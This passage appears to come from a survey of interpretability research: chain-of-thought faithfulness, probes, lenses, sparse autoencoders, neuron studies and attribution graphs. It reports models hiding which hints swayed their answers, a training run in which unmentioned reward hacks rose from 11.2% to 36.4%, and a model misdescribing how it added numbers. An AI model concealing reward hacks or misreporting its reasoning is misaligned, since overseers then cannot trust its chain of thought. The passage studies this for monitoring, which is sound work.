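| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |

Qwen3.5-27B had the highest rate of all 12 models by the second method but the seventh highest by the first. For hints that cited a professor, the overall rate was 97.3% by the second method and 53.9% by the first. The models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but in almost half the cases gave other reasons for their answer. Such a text counts as faithful if faithfulness only requires naming an influence, but not if it also requires acknowledging how much the influence mattered.

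R1's faithfulness rate was almost twice as high in Young's study as in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The rate also depends on which model judges the texts. In a later replication, Claude 3 Opus rated R1's texts much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its figure was close to Anthropic's original one. No one has established which judge is right. These rates are therefore more useful for comparing models or hints within a study than for estimating how often models in general explain themselves truthfully.

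In that replication, all 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models may solve a problem on a second attempt without needing the hint, but the median was still 19 points when questions where this happened were excluded. Young cites a similar result for logic puzzles, on which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A wrong hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, so the model may have to address the conflict in what it writes, whereas it may be able to use a right hint without comment. Tests that use only wrong hints may therefore make models look more faithful than they are when given correct information.

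Training can also change how much the text reveals. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses a small experimental run in which the training process took the chain of thought into account. During the run, the share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the chain of thought from the training process, the share stayed about the same.

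In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for writing reasoning that reduced uncertainty about their answers. This made the reasoning more consistent with the models' outputs and more relevant to their final answers. It doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a text can predict an answer perfectly without giving the real reason for it.

### Whether readers can follow the steps

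Even if a text contains everything that mattered, a reader still has to work out which steps led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They used 30 texts in which R1 and Qwen3-32B solved 15 easy arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence from a text, kept the others, and had the model write a later sentence again. If M is the model, q the question and sₜ the original later sentence, then sₜ depends on the deleted sentence s꜀ if

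M(q, the sentences before sₜ without s꜀) differs in meaning from sₜ

The model always chose its most probable next token, so chance couldn't explain a difference. Another model compared the old and new sentences, and the researchers used only clear cases.

Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Every question showed the text up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which affected the target. Participants also saw what the model wrote in place of the target when that one sentence was missing. On average they found the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and the best participant scored 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better, and neither did people who took longer. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but the majority was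 right on only 40% of these (42% according to the paper's abstract).

One of the texts concerned James's sprints, and its target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model went on to write about what to find first. A reader looking for the source of the number might choose an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the model would still have the number from the question without it.

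In this case, the deleted sentence affected what the model wrote next but had little to do with the calculation. The test covers effects on a text's order and style as well as on its results, and people may be better at tracing effects on the results. The problems were also so easy that the models might have solved them without writing anything. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that people can tell from the text alone what each sentence does. People's success also depended on the model. They averaged 37.8% on R1's texts and 20.9%, which is worse than guessing, on Qwen's.

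### Whether the text deserves to be called thought

In their position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University argue against calling such texts thoughts or reasoning traces, and prefer "intermediate tokens". They say the other names suggest steps like those a person would take, and so lead users to believe they are watching the model think. They regard words such as "aha" and "hmm" as likely continuations of the text, not signs of insight.

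Kambhampati's team takes its main evidence from training experiments. *Researchers say AI's "chains of thought" are not signs of human-like reasoning*, an article in The Decoder, describes experiments the team cites in which models learned from deliberately nonsensical or incorrect intermediate steps. Some of these models did better than models that learned from coherent steps. Other studies found almost no relationship between the correctness of the intermediate steps and that of the final answer. The team concludes that the tokens work as a useful addition to the prompt, whatever they appear to mean.

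These experiments show that a model can reach the right answer after writing nonsense, so a coherent text before a right answer isn't enough to show that the model followed it. But a text that means nothing to a reader may still carry results that the model needs, like the Catalan program that adds 10 to every number. A model can also benefit from text that carries no results, such as filler tokens. To find out which is happening, researchers have to alter the text and see whether the answer changes. Results for models trained on nonsense needn't apply to a model that learned to write steps because they helped it solve hard problems.

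On hard problems, the content of the text makes a large difference. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of Greenblatt's competition problems without writing anything, 51% with filler, and about 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of its own reasoning. More filler wouldn't have raised the score to that level, since very large amounts often made models worse. Extra positions therefore account for only a small part of the benefit, and the rest must come from tokens the model chose in response to the problem. This fits the theoretical result that written tokens let a transformer take more steps in sequence.

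Experiments with hints show a similar pattern. When a hint names an option, models can follow it without mentioning it. When Emmons and colleagues gave models hints that required a calculation to get the answer, the models wrote the calculation out. This result has since held in eleven models. Anthropic had noted that its own questions were too easy to require a chain of thought, and that a model might be unable to hide its real reasoning on harder ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise says that when models think out loud, more of the relevant computation happens in natural language.

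Kambhampati's team is right that the reasoning a model writes down is not a transcript of what happens inside it, but calling it a mere addition to the prompt understates its role when a problem needs many steps. Then it does what a person's written working does, and people's working also leaves out how they got each line. Which problems need written reasoning depends on the model. When the prompt repeated the question five times, Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the problems that it estimated would take a strong school competitor three to four minutes, without writing any reasoning. Models with better pretraining should be able to solve harder problems this way.

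## Reading concepts from a model's activations

When a model answers without writing anything first, no text shows how it reached the answer, and even a chain of thought leaves out how the model produced each line. Researchers therefore try to translate the model's activations from numbers into something people can read. Depending on the method, the result may be a score for one property, a ranked list of tokens, a set of features or a paragraph of English. Each method relies on an assumption about how the model stores information, which limits what the method can find.

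### Probes

A linear probe tests for one property, which researchers choose in advance. They collect activations from texts for which they already know the answer and look for a direction that separates the activations with the property from those without it. A simple version uses the two averages:

d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Here μ₁ is the average activation with the property, μ₀ is the average without it, and dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1. The score of a new activation h is h · d, the sum of the products of matching entries in h and d.

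Suppose activations had only two entries, and we wanted to know whether "bank" refers to money or to a river. Two texts about money give (3, 5) and (5, 5), which average (4, 5). Two texts about rivers give (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). The averages score 6.4 and 1.4, so the halfway point is 3.9. A new activation of (4, 3) scores 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, so the probe classifies it as money. An activation of (5, 0) scores 3.0, so the probe classifies it as river.

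Researchers who use the probe assume that the property corresponds to a single direction, and they can find only what they thought to label. Bau Lab, a research group that studies how neural networks work internally, adds that a probe's results may not reflect how the model does the task it was trained for.

### Lenses

The logit lens needs no labels. It treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one:

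p = softmax(W N(h))

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, N is the rescaling the model normally applies at the end, and W is the unembedding matrix. The result is a probability for every token. *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, from Oliver's Notes, describes a typical progression in which early layers often yield common words, middle layers may yield partial hypotheses, and late layers usually yield the token the model outputs. For the prompt about the state containing Dallas, "Texas" might rank high in the middle layers and "Austin" in the last ones.

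This can work because layers add to a running total, so a middle layer's vector may already be close to the form that the unembedding matrix expects. But nothing guarantees that it is. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call the logit lens "often brittle" and add a correction for each layer:

p = softmax(W N(Ah + b))

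Training adjusts only A and b, leaving the model unchanged, to bring the reading close to the model's final prediction. This makes the tuned lens a more reliable guide to where the prediction is heading, but a less reliable one to what the model has already worked out. If the word "Dallas" alone makes "Austin" a likely answer, the correction could learn that association and show "Austin" before the model has derived it.

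### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

According to the idea of superposition, a model can represent far more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. If only A is active, the activation is (1, 0), and its scores along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A later layer that ignores negative scores recovers A perfectly. If A and B are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B both come out at half strength.

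Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active together, and most concepts are irrelevant to most texts. A space with thousands of dimensions instead of two has room for an enormous number of directions that barely interfere. But superposition also makes single neurons hard to interpret. In the example, the first neuron's activation goes up with A and down with both B and C. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

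A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from a company that specialises in interpretability, describes it as a two-layer network with a penalty that keeps most of its hidden units inactive. The first layer turns the activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, none of them negative. The second multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

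‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a model's activations accurately while using few features. In one small language model, this method split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Researchers don't have to choose the features in advance, but they or another model must label each one afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most.

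The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn features that don't match the model's own concepts. In the triangle example, representing (0.5, 0.87) as A plus B incurs a penalty of 2λ, because both have strength 1. A single new feature pointing in that direction would incur only λ. If A were "red" and B "triangle", and they often occurred together, the autoencoder might therefore learn a feature for "red triangle" even though the model combines two separate concepts. This matters for the internal-format question because recombining separate parts is one mark of a language of thought.

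Sparse autoencoders also assume that features combine by addition. According to a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, this matters more than whether each feature has only one dimension. Researchers could adapt existing methods to features with several dimensions, but they would have to start again if features did not combine by addition.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

A newer method produces whole paragraphs. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. The first receives an activation in place of a token's vector and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and the researchers report

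share of variance explained = 1 − (average error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The pair first learned from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

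In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Descriptions of its activations at the end of this line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the next line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in a description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house". The descriptions therefore captured, though incompletely, something that affected the output.

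The training objective doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which describes a similar, independently developed method, warns that the text only has to help rebuild the vector and that the model writing it can add reasoning of its own. The two copies could even have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the second copy was apparently using the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

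But the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model is planning that way. They therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test with other methods. For example, a rigged tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool replied. Attribution graphs, which estimate how features affect one another and the output, supported this.

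Descriptions also lose information. In Chalnev's tests, probes always classified activations better than descriptions did. A probe is therefore better when researchers know what they are looking for, but a description may reveal something they hadn't thought of.

### The dispute over neurons

For several years, superposition seemed a good reason not to study neurons directly. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the evidence for superposition was an error. Cammarata had helped collect that evidence from image-recognition models. The best-known example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both. People could interpret almost none of the neurons in that model's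 last layer. After Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea, as when a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The second choice is particularly flexible, since only "diy" connects "iy" to "do it yourself".

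In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with more systematic tests at Goodfire. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, although comparing against random text made the task easier. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

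Anthropic's contribution looks at what a neuron does instead of what activates it. A neuron in a feed-forward layer always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the tokens a model is disposed to say. They answer three objections to studying neurons:

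| Objection | What Shone and Dunlap found |
|---|---|
| A neuron fires on unrelated inputs | It adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |
| Representations change from layer to layer | A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact |

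One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron activates on both computing and the Bible, but it adds the same thing in each case. Since the program and the evangelist share only a name, what it adds has more to do with a word than with a concept. This is some evidence for word-like parts, at least near the model's output, where it has to produce a word. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the lens describes every vector using tokens.

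Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had also found evidence in favor of using neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that a description in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of a sparse autoencoder's features. But readable neurons don't make a model easy to understand. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

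*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions to the essay, both from before the November studies. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton could be right even if every neuron had a clear label, because a list of labels doesn't show how thousands of neurons work together on one token. Clean neurons also wouldn't remove superposition everywhere. A residual stream with 4,096 entries can't give 100,000 tokens directions that are all at right angles, so some of them have to overlap.

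### Concepts across languages

Several readings of activations suggest that a model uses the same concepts in English and French, which it couldn't do if its concepts were English words. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* quotes a summary of Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude Sonnet, according to which sparse autoencoder features respond to the same concept in different languages and in both text and images. In 2025 Anthropic researchers compared the features active in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the same passages in English, French and Chinese. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and larger than in a smaller model.

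The choice of language seems partly separate from the content. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote any of it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

However, there is evidence that the middle stage leans towards English. In 2024 Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models translating between languages other than English. When a model had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, the English "flower" often became the most probable token in the middle layers, before the Chinese word replaced it near the end. Wendler and colleagues preferred the explanation that the model uses abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones,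 though the result could also mean that the model translates through English.

The logit lens can't distinguish between these explanations because its output is always a ranking of tokens. Even if the model held a concept of a flower that belonged to no language, English tokens would probably rank first in a model trained mostly on English. A later experiment by Dumas and colleagues supports the explanation that the model uses an abstract concept. They averaged a concept's activations over several languages and inserted the average into a translation prompt. The model translated at least as well as before. If it had been relying on one particular language's word for the concept, mixing in the other languages should have made its translation worse.

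### Contents that have no token

Board games are a clearer case because researchers know exactly what a model would need to represent. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in Othello, in which players place discs on a board and turn over their opponent's. The model received only the names of the squares played, without a board or the rules, and learned to predict legal moves. The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified about a fifth of the squares. Probes with an extra layer, which can detect more complicated patterns, misclassified 1.7%, compared with 26.2% when the same kind of probe was used on a model with random weights.

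The linear probes had failed because they used the labels "black" and "white". In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes became almost perfect. The formula for the two-dimensional probe shows why the original labels failed. If the model stores "mine" and "theirs", a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next. Over a whole game, the average activations for black and white are therefore almost the same, so μ₁ − μ₀ is close to zero. Adam Karvonen similarly found that linear probes could recover the board and estimate the players' skill from the activations of a model trained on chess games.

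The Othello model's token list contained only moves, so no token meant "this square holds one of my discs". The model had to work out this property from the whole sequence of moves, and a logit lens could not have revealed it. The model's representation of the board is more like the mental models in Byrne and Johnson-Laird's experiments than like a sentence, although reading each square separately doesn't show that the model arranges the squares spatially.

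Other contents are not discrete. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A lens would turn any point on this circle into a list of day names, which would make the contents look like words, though the circle also contains the days' order and distances. A natural language autoencoder has a stronger form of this bias because it describes everything in sentences. At a score of 0.7, its description leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, which might include whatever is hardest to put into words.

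### Reasoning operations

Researchers can also probe for what a model is doing, rather than what it is representing. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) split three models' written reasoning on mathematics problems into passages and had GPT-5 assign each to one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, dividing a problem into parts or doing arithmetic. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 76.2% of a sample. The researchers then compressed the activations, computed a direction for each operation with the formula for d, and tested it on held-out passages.

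The directions separated the operations best in the middle layers. This might only mean that arithmetic contains many digits, or that final answers come last. So the researchers trained other classifiers on the words alone and on position alone. The scores below give the chance that a passage with the right operation ranks above one with a different operation, averaged over operations, where guessing would give 0.5:

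| Information used | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the reasoning | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words in the passage | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Activations | 0.937 | 0.899 |

Wording and position explain a lot, but not everything. On passages containing words typical of a different operation, the score for Qwen3-8B was still 0.919. Among passages from similar positions, it ranged from 0.916 to 0.973. The same token's activations also varied with the operation around it, and blocking the model's access to its earlier reasoning affected the activations at the start of a passage.

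These controls rule out the possibility that the activations reflect only individual words. But the classifiers for wording ignored word order and the surrounding text, whereas GPT-5 read the text to assign the labels. A model that merely understood its own text well would also have activations that matched those labels. The result shows that models represent the role of a passage as well as its words, but not that the "deduction" direction carries out deductions. Jeong and colleagues don't claim that their categories describe the model's hidden computation.

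### Why readable information may be unused

A successful probe shows that an activation contains some information, but the model may never use it. Much of what the residual stream holds could be left over from earlier steps. In the "bank" example, suppose all later layers respond only to the direction (0.8, −0.6). Adding (3, 4) to an activation raises the probe's score by 5, enough to change its classification of a typical "bank" from river to money. But it changes the activation along (0.8, −0.6) by 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, so the model's output would stay the same.

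A probe can even succeed on a model that has learned nothing. Probes on the random-weight Othello model gave the right answer for almost three-quarters of the squares, partly because the moves reveal a lot about the board and random layers don't destroy this information. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders can also yield plausible explanations of random networks. Their title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon, where a standard analysis without proper statistical correction found apparent responses to pictures of people. They argue that researchers should test every explanation against explicit alternatives.

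Changing an activation is a better test of whether the model uses it. When Li and colleagues altered the Othello model's activations so that a probe read a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped activations between language models. They took one model's activation at "France", rotated and rescaled it, and put it in place of another model's activation at "Germany" in "The capital of Germany is". Across 12 models, the swaps produced the intended answer, here "Paris", in a median of 41% of cases, compared with 55% when the replacement came from the same model. A rotation mixes all the entries of a vector, so these models share the arrangement of concepts relative to one another rather than the meaning of individual numbers. Even a model's own activation for "France" often failed to change the answer,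 so one readable activation is only part of what the model uses to recall a capital.

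## Tracing a computation by intervening on it

Copying an activation from one prompt into another shows whether a model uses the information at that place in the network. By repeating this throughout the network, researchers can work out where the model uses each piece of information and in what order. They use these results to try to recover a procedure rather than just a single concept.

### Activation patching

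Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use pairs of prompts like this one, in which ¬ means "not":

- Clean: A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is
- Corrupted: A is True, B is True, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is

The right answer is "True" for the clean prompt and "False" for the corrupted one. The researchers run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations. They then run it on the corrupted prompt, but at one layer and one text position they put in the stored activation and let the model continue from there. They measure how far this moves the model towards the clean answer:

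D = P(True) − P(False)

effect of the patch = D with the patch − D without it

Suppose the corrupted prompt gives "True" a probability of 0.1 and "False" 0.9, so that D is −0.8. If the patch changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, D becomes 0.4 and the effect is 1.2.

Repeating this at every layer and position produces a map of where the model holds the information that determines its answer. The two prompts are identical up to the value of B, so patching any earlier position changes nothing. Patching the value of B itself changes the answer in early layers, because everything afterwards depends on it, but has less effect once other positions have received the value. In the last layers the final position matters most, because the model makes its prediction there.

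The choice of prompts limits what the map can show. Both prompts contain the word "or", so this pair can't reveal where the model processes that word. Patching also doesn't show what an activation represents or what the model does with it.

### How an attribution graph is built

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method intended to supply this missing information. For a given prompt, it produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affected which others as the model computed its output.

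The researchers first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what these layers add to the residual stream. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. The substitute is an imperfect copy, and in a small test model, the version with substitute layers chose the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts, though the researchers had excluded the easiest prompts.

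For the prompt they want to study, they therefore add back whatever the substitute gets wrong. They also fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, and the direct effect of one feature on another is now a simple product:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.0. If a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to the same feature, it contributes 1.2. Together they give "say Austin" an input of 2.2.

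Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They convert each effect into a share of its target's total input, multiply the shares along each path, and add the results. For example, if "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin", this path gives "Dallas" a 30% influence on "say Austin". Removing the least influential features typically leaves a tenth of the original number while losing about 20% of the explanation. The researchers then group related features by hand, such as several that respond to Texas in different contexts.

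The graph describes the substitute model, which might compute the same output differently from the original. So the final step is to suppress or strengthen groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second feature of removing the first. The predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

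Fixing the attention weights means the graph can't show why the model attended to one position and not another. When Haiku chose 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because B was the label of the correct option, but not how it knew which option was correct.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku and report that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They can therefore show that a mechanism exists, but not that it is common.

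### From Dallas to Austin

For the Dallas question, the graph shows the model reaching "Austin" through "Texas", and interventions in the original model support this. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

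In a more specific test, the researchers replaced the intermediate result, the "Texas" features, with the features that represented California in a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce this answer. But the graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses the two-step route and the memorised link at the same time.

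The swap therefore confirms that the model doesn't need a written token between the steps here. The mechanism probably isn't specific to the Dallas prompt. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group and label the features automatically, and it found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of 100 similar prompts. A labelled group is weaker evidence than a successful swap, but it would be surprising if so many of these groups played no role.

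Keller and Eisenmann conclude from circuit research that symbolic intermediate representations have emerged in language models. The swap partly supports this, because "California" can replace "Texas" as one word can replace another in a sentence. But how well a replacement fits is a matter of degree, whereas a symbol in a formula either fits or doesn't. When the researchers inserted places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to make the features stronger to change the answer.

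Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence of separate parts. They asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that they could separately change the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applied to, and the language of the answer. Inserting synonym features from an English prompt made the model produce a synonym in whichever language it was using, although the features had to be six times their normal strength. Replacing "small" with "hot" also worked in all three languages. Recombining parts this way is one of the properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect of a language of thought, and here the parts aren't words of any one language.

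People can also answer the Dallas question in two steps, and someone thinking aloud might well say "Texas". But nobody can replace the representation of Texas in a person's brain with one of California to check whether the answer depended on that step.

### 36 + 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, rather than working from right to left. One path estimates the size of the total, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". The other deals only with the last digits. It contains a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and this activates features for a sum ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

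Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in schools:

| | Traced procedure | Procedure the model described |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Looks up that 6 and 9 give a 5 | Adds 6 and 9 to get 15 |
| Tens | Estimates the total at about 92 | Carries the 1 and adds 3, 5 and 1 |
| Order | Both at once | Last digit first |

The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, so the prospect of having to explain its answer had not made the model switch to the school method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add through a separate process. Its explanation resembles the mistaken ones that Nisbett and Wilson collected from people.

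Interventions largely confirm that the two paths are separate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The estimate of the total was mostly intact, but the last digit was now the last digit of 9 + 9. This explanation doesn't always work. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

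The model also uses the last-digit feature when it hasn't been asked to add, which it couldn't do with a memorised answer to "36 + 59". In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps the model predict the year 1995, because adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

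The addition example supports the same answer to the between-steps question as the Dallas example, since neither the estimate nor the last digit appears in the text. The answer to the internal-format question is mixed, because the last digit is discrete, like a symbol, but the estimate is approximate. People also memorise sums of one-digit numbers, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, and the Mundurukú can approximately add large collections of dots without words for the totals. Neither fact shows that people combine memorised sums with approximate addition to get an exact answer, as the model does.

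### Rotation or a collection of rules

Other researchers have described arithmetic in language models quite differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion weights. They found that the models represent a number a by its size together with its position on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

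A line and a circle together make a helix, so the paper calls this a generalised helix. Each circle works like the dial of a clock. On the dial with 10 positions, the hand points to 6 for 36 and to 9 for 59. Turning the hand from 0 by 6 positions and then by 9 leaves it at 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. On the dial with 100 positions, the hand ends at 95.

To test whether the models use this helix, the researchers patched an idealised version of it into a prompt with a different first number. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, patching in the helix had up to 86% of the effect of patching in the original activation, compared with 37% for a polynomial curve, which has no circles. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both numbers' helices to the final position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

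Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked at individual neurons in the same family of models and found what they call a bag of heuristics. They patched activations between prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =" to find which neurons mattered. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers. One of them becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range more likely. No single neuron determines that 226 − 68 is 158, but more neurons promote 158 than any other number. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a simple rule of this kind, counting any overlap above 60% as a match.

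The two accounts are more compatible than they sound, because the first is mainly about how the model stores numbers and the second about what neurons do with them. A neuron that reads the 10-position dial will appear to follow a rule about last digits. Adjacent positions are 36 degrees apart on that dial but only 3.6 degrees apart on the 100-position dial, where a small error would blur the exact number but preserve its rough size. The dials therefore offer much the same information as Haiku's two paths, a connection Ameisen and colleagues also make.

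They do conflict over whether the model has one general method. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that it rotates the helix using an identity from trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the rotation step in the model, and a large collection of separate rules might produce the same helix for the sum. They acknowledge that rotation may be only one of several methods the model uses. Ameisen and colleagues found features that aren't periodic, such as one for numbers that begin with 95. The evidence that models represent numbers as a helix is therefore stronger than the evidence that they add by rotating it.

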